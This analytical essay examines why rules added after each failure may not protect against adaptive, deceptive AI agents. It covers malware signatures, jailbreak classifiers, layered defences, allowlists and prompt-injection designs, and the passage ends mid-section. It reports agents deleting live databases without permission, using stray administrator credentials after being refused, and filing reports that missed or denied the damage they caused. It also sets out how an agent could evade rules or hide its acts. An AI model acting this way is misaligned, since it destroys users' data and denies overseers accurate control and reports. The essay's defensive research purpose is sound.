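# Limits of reactive signature-based defences against adaptive deceptive AI agents

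## How signature-based defences work

A signature is a pattern taken from an observed bad act and used to recognise that act again. A signature-based defence keeps a list of such patterns, compares each new file, message or command with the list, and flags or blocks whatever matches. Antivirus programs and many network intrusion detectors and spam filters have worked this way for decades. Developers now apply the same method to AI agents. In these programs, a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or querying a database, and carries them out through software tools.

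A rule is an instruction to flag or block whatever matches a signature or some other condition. A defence is reactive if it gains a new rule only after a failure. Against a threat that stays the same, each new rule removes one weakness and makes the system safer. But a capable AI agent may hide what it does and change its behaviour once a rule blocks it, which makes it much less clear how much protection a new rule adds when there are already many.

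### The reactive loop

Defenders notice a failure, isolate its cause, extract a pattern that distinguishes it, test the pattern on harmless activity, and deploy the rule. *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection* (Griffin, Schneider and colleagues) describes how the antivirus company Symantec did this for malware (harmful software). Symantec noticed new malware mostly because customers and competitors sent in samples. In 2008 it saw more than a million distinct samples, more than in all earlier years combined. The paper presents Hancock, a research system that starts from such samples. Malware authors often wrap a program in a compressed or scrambled shell, so Hancock first unwraps the file and translates its machine code into readable instructions.

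The simplest pattern it could extract is a hash, a short value computed from the whole file. A hash almost never matches a harmless program, but it typically covers exactly one malware file. Hancock looks for something broader: a run of 48 bytes of code that many members of a malware family share and that harmless programs almost never contain. To estimate how rare a run is, Hancock learns from a large collection of harmless software how often each byte follows the four bytes before it, then multiplies the 48 probabilities. For the byte e after the bytes abcd, the estimate is

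p(e | abcd) = (1 − ε) × count(abcde) / count(abcd) + ε × p(e | bcd), with ε = √32 / (√32 + √count(abcd)).

The weight ε shifts the estimate towards the shorter context bcd when the longer context abcd is rare. The two contexts get equal weight if abcd occurs 32 times in the collection, but the shorter one's weight falls to 1/11 if abcd occurs 3,200 times. Hancock rejects any run whose estimated probability is too high. It also rejects runs that appear in malware files with little else in common, since such code probably comes from a programming library that harmless software uses too.

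The signatures are then tested on harmless activity. Symantec regularly ran its signatures against several terabytes of harmless programs and required a false alarm rate below 0.1%. Such a test is reliable only if the collection represents the software that users run. Symantec had earlier bought a similar technique from IBM and found that it raised many false alarms. Symantec's engineers thought this was because IBM served mainly companies, whose software is easier to sample than the much wider range on home computers. Signatures that pass go out to users, which for Symantec meant supplying hundreds of millions of people several dozen times a day.

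An AI agent that deletes database tables without permission can set off the same sequence. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026), who leads engineering at the database software company Prisma, describes a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables. A loss like that is noticeable without a detector. It happened because a settings file pointed at the live database and the tool didn't check for this before carrying out the command.

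The pattern must match the deletion without blocking ordinary work. *VEPA* (2026), which proposes deriving guardrails from observed failures, writes each rule as a pair (φ, d), where φ is a condition on recorded features of an action and d is a decision. For the dropped tables, φ might be "action = drop table AND database = live AND human approval = none", with d = refuse. In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), the agent itself drafts the rule after an incident. In the paper's example, an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected directory, and the resulting rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into user folders, which covers much more than the incident. Developers can also derive rules from many failures at once. *AgentGuard* (2026) condensed 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 guardrails and reserved 100 separate tasks for testing them.

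*VEPA* is designed so that each update preserves decisions that were already correct. AIR's procedure puts new rules into use without separately testing them on harmless plans, which is risky. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) logged the failures of AI agents in a personal document repository over six weeks. A guard there blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and made the same mistake again weeks later.

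Version 6.15 of Prisma's tool refuses the most destructive commands from any caller it recognises as an agent until a human consents. Madden thinks this is not enough, and version 8, which the article promotes, has no command for wiping the database.

### Kinds of detector and their errors

A detector is any mechanism, from a fixed rule to a trained classifier, that labels acts as bad or harmless. Signature matching is the simplest kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) describes it as very effective against known threats but largely ineffective against unknown threats and many variants of known ones. In the guide's example, a signature for a malicious attachment named "freepics.exe" does not match "freepics2.exe". Signature matching also checks one event at a time, so it misses an attack made up of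 several events if none of them looks bad by itself.

Signature matching is fast and rarely wrong about what it flags. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from a Tencent security laboratory, use more than 1,400 signature rules to find known weaknesses in AI software, but they use other methods for flaws that no fixed rule can express. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested detectors of unauthorised AI agents on office computers. Its signature detector raised no alarm on 9 harmless workloads. It found the listed products but none of the 12 agents on the same machine that belonged to no known product. That failure follows from the test's design, so it illustrates the limit of signatures but does not measure how often unlisted agents occur in practice.

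Unlike signature-based detectors, anomaly detectors build a profile of normal activity over days or weeks and flag large departures from it, such as web traffic taking up far more than its usual 13% of a network's capacity. They can catch previously unseen attacks, but they also flag harmless events, such as a large monthly file transfer that did not occur during the training period. If the profile keeps updating, malicious activity that grows slowly enough can become part of it.

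An allowlist names the permitted acts and blocks everything else, so it needs neither a description of an attack nor statistics. Database permissions are a familiar example. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave agents only the rights that database vendors recommend for routine work. Those rights excluded dropping tables, but on nearly every system they included deleting individual rows, so an agent could still do plenty of damage using only permitted acts. Real products combine allowlists with other kinds of defence. *RATION* (2026), an access-control system for agents, blocks any call to a tool outside its allowlist. When a call would exceed one of its behavioural thresholds, the system holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the threshold by half to avoid interrupting again at the same level.

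Every detector makes two sorts of error. Suppose an agent performs 10,000 acts in a month, of which 100 are bad:

| | Detector flags the act | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad acts | 80 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless acts | 99 (false alarms) | 9,801 | 9,900 |

If a detector catches 80% of bad acts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, more than half of its flags will be wrong when the base rate, the share of all acts that are bad, is 1%. Out of 10,000 acts, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 99. According to the NIST guide, no detector can eliminate both missed bad acts and wrong flags, and changing the settings to reduce one usually increases the other.

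Signature-based defences miss attacks for two main reasons. The first is polymorphism, changing the form of an attack while keeping its effect. Changing one byte is enough to defeat a hash. A better signature matches an invariant, a feature that every working version of the attack must share, if one exists and the defender can find it. The second reason is the zero-day, an attack that uses a weakness the defender does not yet know about. A purely reactive defence has an exposure window for every new kind of attack, which lasts from the attack's first use until the defender deploys a rule that stops it.

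### Adaptive adversaries and deceptive agents

An adversary is adaptive if its behaviour changes in response to the defence, as when a malware author rewrites a program because antivirus software has begun to catch it. New forms of failure do not prove adaptation. The most common failure in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository was outdated documentation. Each new check stopped one form, and within one to nine days a different form appeared. This happened because the files kept changing and statements that no check covered became outdated, not because anything was trying to get past the checks.

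An agent is deceptive if it acts to give its overseers a false picture of what it does or aims at. A false statement alone is weak evidence of this. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). According to Kaya and colleagues, the agent then told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. It is unclear whether the agent made up that answer or was mistaken. In Kaya and colleagues' own trials, at least 4% of the reports that agents wrote after causing damage missed or denied the change. These trials used small models, which could easily make such errors out of confusion.

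An agent can be adaptive without being deceptive, and the reverse. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, Kaya and colleagues' agents used an administrator's credential they had come across, mostly after the database had refused a request. This is a change of behaviour in response to a defence, and it requires no concealment. An agent that files the same false report after every task is deceptive but not adaptive, and one fixed rule that compares reports with system logs would keep catching it. An agent can also cause serious harm without adapting or deceiving. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's live database. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, when the founder asked for an explanation, the agent admitted that it had guessed and acted without permission.

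Deception and adaptation also interfere with the loop at different points. Deception makes it harder to notice a failure and isolate its cause, and nobody can write a signature for an act they don't know about. Xiao and colleagues have the agent judge whether its own last step caused an incident, which is reasonable for an honest agent that makes mistakes but a poor arrangement for one that hides them. Adaptation matters after a rule is deployed, when the agent changes its behaviour and the rule, though correct, no longer matches it.

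### Three meanings of "progressively safer"

People who say that a growing set of rules makes a system safer may mean that known failures recur less often, which is the easiest claim to support. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed one past failure, in which an agent added a component but didn't update the documented totals. The failure recurred in all three runs without the relevant check and in neither of the two completed runs with it. Xiao and colleagues also report that AIR prevented recurrences in more than 95% of cases.

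A stronger claim is that the defence catches a larger share of all bad acts, 80 out of 100 in the table above. Establishing this requires counting the misses, which a log of known failures omits. On a single day, two audits of the whole repository found 35 of the 48 documentation failures that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded. Until then, the log had made the problem look much smaller than it was, even though no deception was involved.

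The third meaning is less expected harm. If agents attempt bad acts of type i on average nᵢ times a month, the defence catches a share cᵢ of them, and each miss does damage dᵢ, then

expected harm = Σ nᵢ × (1 − cᵢ) × dᵢ.

Harm can fall without any change in detection. The PocketOS database was hosted on Railway, where the agent's deletion command took effect immediately. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that such deletions can now be reversed for 48 hours, and Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) presents the change as a response to the incident. An agent with the same credential could still issue the same command today, so the change lowers dᵢ without affecting cᵢ.

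The reverse can happen too. Suppose an agent drops 10 tables each month, costing $1,000 each, and overwrites live records twice each month, costing $5,000 each time. The defender adds a rule that blocks every attempt to drop a table.

| | Tables dropped | Records overwritten | Share of bad acts caught | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 10 | 2 | 0 of 12 | $20,000 |
| After, other behaviour unchanged | 0 | 2 | 10 of 12 (83%) | $10,000 |
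| After, 2 of the 10 blocked attempts lead to an overwrite | 0 | 4 | 10 of 14 (71%) | $20,000 |

In the last row, the known failure no longer occurs and the share of bad acts caught has risen from zero to 71%, but the harm is unchanged. If a fraction s of blocked attempts leads to another act that nobody catches, the rule reduces harm only when s × (damage of the new act) is less than the damage of the old one, which here means s must be below one in five. The defender's record of blocked commands shows ten successes a month whether or not the rule reduces harm, and it doesn't include an estimate of s.

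## The case for turning each failure into a rule

People who favour writing a rule after every failure think most attacks are repeats, because attackers reuse what works. In their view, a defender who can easily recognise repeats has dealt with most of the problem. A new rule leaves total harm unchanged only if attackers replace the blocked acts with others that nobody catches, and they think this is uncommon.

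Rules are easy to add and check. Yang and colleagues keep theirs as short text entries, separate from the program that applies them, so anyone can add one without changing the program. One entry recognises Dify, a platform for building agents, mainly by looking for the product's name in the page title. Somebody who doubts an alarm can read the entry and repeat the check. A language model could do the same job, but Yang and colleagues argue that it would be slower and less reproducible and would find nothing more. How precise a rule is depends on what it checks. Some of theirs request a file that should be private and confirm that it contains a credential, which comes close to proof. Another 87 of the 1,443 vulnerability rules name no affected version and raise an alarm whenever the product is present.

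Sharing rules reduces losses further. Suppose 10,000 companies run the same agent, and one attack would cost each of them $1,000. If reports from the first 20 victims lead to a rule that protects the rest in time, the total loss is $20,000 instead of $10 million. Symantec's customers benefited in this way from samples that other customers had sent in.

This only works if the other companies face the same attack. Valizadeh and van Dijk (2019), in *On the Convergence Rates of Learning-based Signature Generation Schemes*, observe that people who spread malware widely usually leave it unchanged after releasing it. Something similar may be true of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a language model to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it thinks the most likely route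 to serious misuse is a person finding a working jailbreak on the internet. Both claims are informed judgements about how attackers behave, and neither source measures what share of attacks are repeats.

### How fast a defence has to learn

Valizadeh and van Dijk also give the argument a mathematical form. Their attacker is a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Each attempted infection may give the defender a sample, and more samples make a better signature. They write f(l) for the chance that the defence filters the next attempt after collecting l samples. The miss rate is then 1 − f(l), and they study miss rates of the form

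1 − f(l) = (A / (A + l))^α.

Learning is slower when the constant A is larger, and misses decline more steeply once learning is under way when the exponent α is larger. If A = 100, a defender with 100 samples still misses half of all attempts when α = 1 and a quarter when α = 2.

If every attempt reaches a vulnerable machine and gives the defender a sample, the expected number of successful attacks in N attempts is the sum of their miss rates. This sum is about 100 × N / (100 + N) for α = 2 and about 100 × ln(1 + N/100) for α = 1.

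| Attempts so far | Expected misses, α = 2 | Expected misses, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 240 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 462 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 921 |

With α = 2, the total stays at about 100 forever. With α = 1, the defence also keeps improving, and after a million attempts only about one in 10,000 gets through, but the total never stops growing. A defence can therefore catch an ever larger share of attacks without capping the total harm they do.

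The paper's own equations give the same answer. Let i be the number of infected machines and j the number of samples. Then

di/dt = p × i × (1 − f(j)) and dj/dt = γ × i,

where p is the rate at which one infected machine reaches vulnerable ones and γ is the rate at which it supplies samples. Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

di/dj = (p/γ) × (A / (A + j))^α.

Starting from one infected machine and integrating over j gives, for α > 1,

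i ≤ 1 + A × p / ((α − 1) × γ).

In the worked example p equals γ, so the limit for α = 2 is 101, which is the first infected machine plus 100 misses. For α = 1 the integral is a logarithm, which grows without limit, and for α < 1 it grows even faster. Valizadeh and van Dijk conclude that a defence contains the worm only if α is greater than 1.

Their result is encouraging about fast attackers, because a worm that spreads ten times as quickly also supplies samples ten times as quickly, so p/γ and the limit stay the same. They apply the model to a worm searching the internet's 4.3 billion addresses for 350,000 vulnerable machines. If the defence doesn't learn from samples, the worm infects all of them. With α = 2, A = 1,000 and a sample from one attempt in a thousand, it infects about 80.

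The model's weak point is its formula for f(l), which was chosen rather than estimated from real signature generators. The paper mentions one real system, Hamsa, whose designers reported a miss rate of 5% after 100 to 500 samples. The curve with A = 100 and α = 2 reaches 5% at about 350 samples, so it is at least plausible over that range. But containment depends on how the miss rate changes after that. If it levelled off at 5%, one attack in twenty would succeed indefinitely. The model also assumes that the defender produces each signature and sends it to the whole network without delay.

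Concealment hurts the defender more than speed does. If the defender notices only one attempt in 100, γ is a hundred times smaller and the limit in the worked example rises from 101 to 10,001. Valizadeh and van Dijk therefore expect attackers to gain more from better stealth than from faster attacks. They leave out attackers who feed the defence misleading samples, saying nobody had seen worms do this in practice. That was reasonable for worms, but a deceptive AI agent might both hide its actions and mislead whoever investigates them.

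A variant that the rule doesn't cover sets l back to zero. The table below applies the α = 2 formula to 10,000 attempts by attackers who change at different rates, assuming each new variant restarts the defender's learning.

| Attacker switches to an uncovered variant | Expected misses in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Never | about 99 |
| Every 1,000 attempts | about 910 |
| Every 100 attempts | about 5,000 |
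| Every 10 attempts | more than 9,000 |

The defender learns equally fast in every row, but the rows differ in how long each lesson stays useful. When the attacker switches methods regularly, the total grows in proportion to the number of attempts. Valizadeh and van Dijk suggest giving each new exploit its own f, but their limit on infections assumes an attacker who keeps to one method. Someone who favours rules can reply that a good rule should cover unseen variants, either by matching an invariant, for instance, or because the defender produced the variants before the attacker did.

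### Rapid response to jailbreaks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried this on language models. They argued that developers had not managed to build a model that resists every jailbreak, and that it might be more practical to notice new jailbreaks quickly and block each whole class after seeing a few examples.

Peng and colleagues took six known jailbreaking strategies and gave the defender a few successful examples of each. A separate language model then attempted 1,000 imitations per strategy, using the same approach to ask for different harmful things. The defender built a new defence from the examples, the imitations and harmless prompts. The researchers tested it on new attacks that used the same six strategies and on altered versions that the defender had not seen. The altered versions represented an attacker who modifies an attack after it is blocked.

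The best of five defences was a classifier that screens prompts before the main model answers. Retraining it after observing one example of each attack strategy cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%, averaged over three models.

The defence closest to a traditional signature was a set of text patterns that a language model wrote and checked against harmless prompts. It cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but lost much more of its effect than the classifier did when the attacks changed. Using all the imitations reduced the average success rate of attacks on the retrained classifier, across both kinds of test, from 12% to about 1.3%. All five defences somewhat increased the number of harmless prompts refused, and the classifier increased it the least.

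So one failure can yield a defence against many related attacks if the defender trains a detector that generalises. The experiment is less informative about adaptive adversaries, because its altered attacks were fixed in advance and nobody tried to beat the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the method might design attacks to evade it. They also assume that the defender can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which a deceptive agent would try to prevent. They think rapid response is not enough by itself where one harmful answer could do great damage.

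### What later classifiers have shown

The models in that study are long out of date, but developers have taken up the method. In 2025 Anthropic tested it on about 16,000 prompts that people had written to try to get past an earlier classifier. The company sorted the prompts by date, trained a new classifier on imitations of the first half and tested it on the second half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is a better test than the one in 2024, because the later prompts include any new ideas people had developed in the meantime. Still, those people were attacking the old classifier and had no chance to respond to the new one.

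On one set of advanced biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Retraining took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though deployment could add days. Anthropic considered the delay acceptable because it was mainly worried about people who would need a model's help for weeks to build a weapon. It expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. An agent that can delete a database in one step leaves much less time to react.

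Anthropic's classifiers are also trained on more than past failures. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), developers train them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, which can be revised as threats change. A new failure therefore improves a detector that already covers many attacks nobody has tried. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break one version. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants took part and four teams won prizes, one of them for passing all eight levels with a single "universal" jailbreak.

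Further testing found two classes of attack that earlier versions handled badly, partly because those versions judged a user's question and the model's answer separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded by having one classifier judge the question and answer together. Unlike adding a rule for each attack, this gives the detector information it lacked before. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, which is about half the rate, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison.

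In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no one found a universal jailbreak for Cunningham and colleagues' final system. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original classifiers, which shows that robustness and a low rate of refusals can improve together. However, experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools. Such tools may matter more as AI gets better at searching for weaknesses.

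A recent case followed the reactive loop almost exactly. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two new Anthropic models after Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models and trained a classifier on the reported behaviour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic gives no figure for modified versions of the technique. Fable 5 returned to general use less than three weeks after the suspension.

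Developers and outsiders sometimes disagree about whether a failure has occurred. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it. Anthropic can also correct a classifier that blocks too much. Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost every biology question at launch, and in August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the rewrite cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

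In all these cases the adversary was a person trying to misuse a model. The results are good evidence that a developer can learn quickly from attacks it sees, but weaker evidence about an AI agent that is itself trying to avoid notice.

### Raising the attacker's costs

A more modest version of the view is that rules are one layer of defence among several. A rule may be worth having even if attackers can get around it, because doing so takes work.

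How much work an attacker must do to evade a rule depends on what the rule recognises. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security researcher David Bianco ranked the clues that defenders use by how hard they are for an attacker to change.

| What the defender recognises, from bottom to top | What the attacker has to do after a block |
|---|---|
| Hash of a file | Change any bit of the file |
| Network address | Switch to another address |
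| Domain name | Register and host a new name, which may take a day or two to spread |
| Traces on a network or machine, such as an oddly spelled program name in web requests | Work out what gave the tool away and alter it |
| A tool, even in modified versions | Find or write another tool and learn to use it |
| A behaviour, such as logging in with stolen credentials, whatever the tool | Learn a different way of working |

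Bianco was reacting to a report by the security company Mandiant that listed the domain names of a hacking group called APT1 and described more than 40 of its tools. Most of the discussion he saw was about the domain names, which the group could easily replace, and he thought defenders were neglecting the more valuable material. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) still uses his ranking as the starting point for making detectors harder to evade.

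In the 2025 jailbreak challenge, the people who completed all eight questions needed about 50 hours on average, and Anthropic was offering up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% and 32.3% when the questions were put in the forms that two successful attacks required. They point out that such a wide gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find others that reduce performance even less.

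The pyramid measures difficulty for attackers largely by the human time needed to rewrite a tool, find a replacement, or train people to use it. An AI agent that writes code well could do much of this in minutes, so defences at the middle levels should deter it less than they deter a criminal group. Rules about behaviour look more promising against agents, but they are harder to write precisely because legitimate users also log in with credentials and delete files.

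### When two layers multiply their protection

Developers who accept that every rule has gaps usually add more layers of defence. Anthropic, for example, combines its classifiers with safety training, limits on who may use a model, and monitoring after the fact. Developers hope that if an attack gets past one layer, another will stop it.

Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of bad acts, and either can block an act without the other. Out of 1,000 bad acts, the first layer misses 100. If the layers' misses are independent, the second layer also misses 10% of those 100, and 10 acts get through. That is the familiar multiplication, 10% × 10% = 1%. In general,

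share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

The last term may be far higher than the second layer's overall miss rate.

| Of the 100 acts the first layer misses, the second also misses | Bad acts that get through | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent) | 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 50 | 5% |
| 100 (same gaps) | 100 | 10% |

In every row, the second layer misses 100 of the 1,000 acts when tested alone, so this result doesn't show how much protection the layer adds. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point about methods for making AI systems safe. It examines how much the failure conditions of seven methods overlap, and notes that methods with identical failures would add nothing to each other.

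Two rule sets built from the same record of past failures could easily end up in the last row. If 900 of the 1,000 acts are repeats and 100 are new, both sets may catch every repeat and miss everything new. Layers that use different information are more likely to fail separately. Cunningham and colleagues combined a classifier that reads the conversation with a simpler detector that reads the model's internal activity while it answers. The two appeared to pick up different signals, and the combination did better than either alone. They tested it on a fixed collection of attacks, so the result doesn't establish that the misses would stay separate against someone trying to get past both.

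The arrangement of the layers matters as well. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues also put detectors in sequence, with a cheap one passing suspicious conversations to a more accurate one. The system refuses only if both flag the conversation, so an attack gets through if either misses it. Two independent detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 19% in this arrangement. Cunningham and colleagues avoided most of this loss by making the first detector very sensitive, and in one version it sent about a tenth of all traffic to the second.

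Even independent layers protect less if the adversary can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing both layers, an agent has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the defender stops the agent at the first alarm, that chance falls to 1%.

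## The case for permitting only known-good actions

Some security engineers would list the actions a program needs and refuse everything else, because they think even a good list of bad actions is the wrong starting point. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made this one of eight principles for protecting information in computers and called it "fail-safe defaults". Under this principle, a program has no access to anything until somebody grants it.

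Refusing actions by default makes a designer's mistakes easier to find. Nobody who designs a large system thinks carefully about every file and command. When the system permits only listed actions, one that the designer forgot will fail, a user will complain, and the designer can correct the list. If the system instead permits anything not forbidden, a forgotten action goes through and may never attract attention.

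Suppose an agent's tools let it perform 1,000 kinds of action. It needs 40 of them for its work, and another 50 are harmful. The defender has thought about 30 of the needed kinds and 20 of the harmful ones.

| | List of forbidden acts | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful kinds still possible | 30 | 0 |
| Needed kinds refused | 0 | 10 |
| How the defender learns of the mistake | Harm occurs and someone notices | A user complains that the agent can't do its work |

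The allowlist does so well in this example because we assume that no action is both needed and harmful. That assumption is often false for AI agents. For example, the database permissions that Kaya and colleagues gave their agents for routine work usually included deleting rows.

### Ranum's case against listing bad things

The security engineer Marcus Ranum made the best-known argument against blocking only known-bad actions in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). He first criticised "Default Permit", the practice of allowing everything that isn't specifically blocked. Early network managers switched off a few risky services and let all other traffic through. Whenever someone found a weakness in a service that was still open, the managers had to decide whether to block it, preferably before an attacker got in. Ranum thought that anyone who had to race attackers in this way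 had chosen the wrong default.

Ranum called the second idea "Enumerating Badness". A typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer. He thought keeping track of the 30 would be much easier.

This comparison exaggerates the defender's work, because one good signature can cover a whole family of viruses and a large company uses far more than 30 programs. But the gap soon widened, as Symantec's count of malware for 2008 suggests. A bigger weakness is that a list of permitted programs doesn't limit what each program does. Most people would put a web browser on the list, and Ranum counted two or three security holes a month in Internet Explorer over ten years.

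Ranum used the same idea for detection in his firewall. The first version searched the system's logs for known signs of trouble. The second discarded every entry he knew to be uninteresting and showed the administrator the rest. It turned up errors that he would never have thought to look for. But somebody has to read the remaining entries, so the method works best when normal activity is repetitive, as it often is on a firewall. An agent that does something different every day would leave many more entries to read.

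The third idea Ranum criticised was "Penetrate and Patch", the practice of attacking a product, fixing whatever flaw turns up, and starting again. If this worked, he argued, Internet Explorer would have had no security holes left by then. He contrasted Internet Explorer with Postfix and Qmail, two mail programs that had had very few flaws. Their designers had divided them into compartments with separate permissions. Ranum chose these examples to support his argument and gave no figures for the mail programs.

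He was less dismissive of patches in practice. In a magazine column, *The Network Police Blotter* (2000), he had already mocked the method as "kludging your way into heaven", but he welcomed software that would install its own security updates, while admitting that this would further legitimise the method.

The security writer Daniel Miessler replied that the 2005 essay was right about how to design systems but of little use to those who have to run them. Most administrators look after software that other people wrote, and they can barely get permission to install patches, let alone rethink the whole design, while unpatched holes cost money. Ranum had anticipated a similar complaint, that nobody can know every program a large company uses, and answered that a chief technology officer ought to know, but this doesn't help an administrator who lacks that officer's authority.

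Miessler's objection applies less to developers of AI agents, who are still choosing which tools to give their agents. But a company that buys a finished agent and connects it to old systems is in much the same position as the administrators he describes.

### Does the argument carry over to language models?

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to language models. Developers do most safety training after a model has learned to predict text, by showing it examples of requests and suitable responses. When a jailbreak appears, they patch that technique, but similar ones may still work. One short phrase overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months. Attackers also had much less work to do than defenders. A new attack required only a new prompt, and bloggers kept lists of prompts that worked, while a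 new defence usually required more training.

The paper's main comparison is with memory errors in programming. In C, a program can reserve 100 slots for data and then write to a 101st, which may overwrite something else the program needs. Attackers can use such errors to take control of a computer. Memory errors account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities, despite decades of work on defences. Languages such as Rust and Python largely prevent these errors, so defenders don't have to recognise each attack. Williams-King and colleagues want AI developers to look for a similar change of design.

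Williams-King and colleagues' claim about the effort attacks require has weakened since early 2025. Both Anthropic's jailbreak challenge and Cunningham and colleagues' later tests showed that breaking a well-defended model can take attackers many hours. These results come from one company's most heavily defended systems, so attacks may still be easy elsewhere. The results also count against the idea that safety added late must work badly, because Anthropic's classifiers were added to a finished model. Williams-King and colleagues allow some exceptions to that idea, such as a secure layer on top of an insecure network.

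The comparison with memory errors is right about the cause, because in both cases a system fails to keep instructions apart from data. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as a single stream, so it may follow instructions in the page's text.

The remedy is harder to apply to agents, because "following an instruction from an untrusted source" has no exact definition that a computer can check, as writing to a 101st slot does. Useful agents also follow such instructions all the time, for example when they learn to use a new tool from its online documentation, whereas no useful program needs to write to a 101st slot. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which is sympathetic to the comparison, acknowledges both difficulties.

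Williams-King and colleagues also recommend formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. They cite a 400,000-line NASA program as an example of the standard that critical software can reach. NASA spent about $30 million a year on it, or $75 per line, and reduced the error rate to 0.01 per 1,000 lines, which is about four errors in total. Ordinary software of that length would contain between 6,000 and 20,000. NASA's engineers could specify the program's job in advance, but Williams-King and colleagues concede that the things people most want to guarantee about AI, such as respect for human intentions, are difficult to state formally.

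### Limiting an agent by design

Developers can restrict what an agent can do even if they can't make its model trustworthy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an operating system treats an unknown program. A separate mechanism checks every action the model requests against an explicit policy. This is attractive if the agent may be deceptive, because the check doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or its account of what it is doing.

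The simplest way to limit an agent is to narrow its permissions. An agent that sorts invoices can have read access to one folder and no way to send email. The defender then doesn't need a detector that recognises stolen invoices in outgoing email.

An agent that must both read outside material and act on the world needs further protection, mainly against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted material must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. The paper gives six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

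In one of these designs, the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything from outside. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to a manager, it plans to read the calendar and then email the manager. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still alter the text of the email.

A stricter design uses two models. The first makes plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while the second reads that text but has no tools. An ordinary program stores the second model's answers under labels such as "address 1", which the first model can use without seeing the contents.

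These designs deliberately give up some flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees.

Information-flow control is more flexible because what it permits depends on what the agent has read so far. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a planner that labels data and uses the labels to enforce fixed policies. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the command line, where an agent can run almost any program.

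Each piece of data in Flowsh has a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When an agent combines several pieces, the result is trusted only if all of them are, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the agent could send data over the network if

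everything it had read was trusted, or the recipient was allowed to read all of it.

Suppose an agent reads a confidential design document and then a research paper from an unknown website. The agent now fails the first condition, and an outside server fails the second, so Flowsh blocks the agent's request to that server. An agent that has read only the public paper can keep using the web. An ordinary allowlist can't distinguish these cases. It must either permit the website in both, which is unsafe, or block it in both, which stops harmless work.

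### What these limits cost in completed tasks

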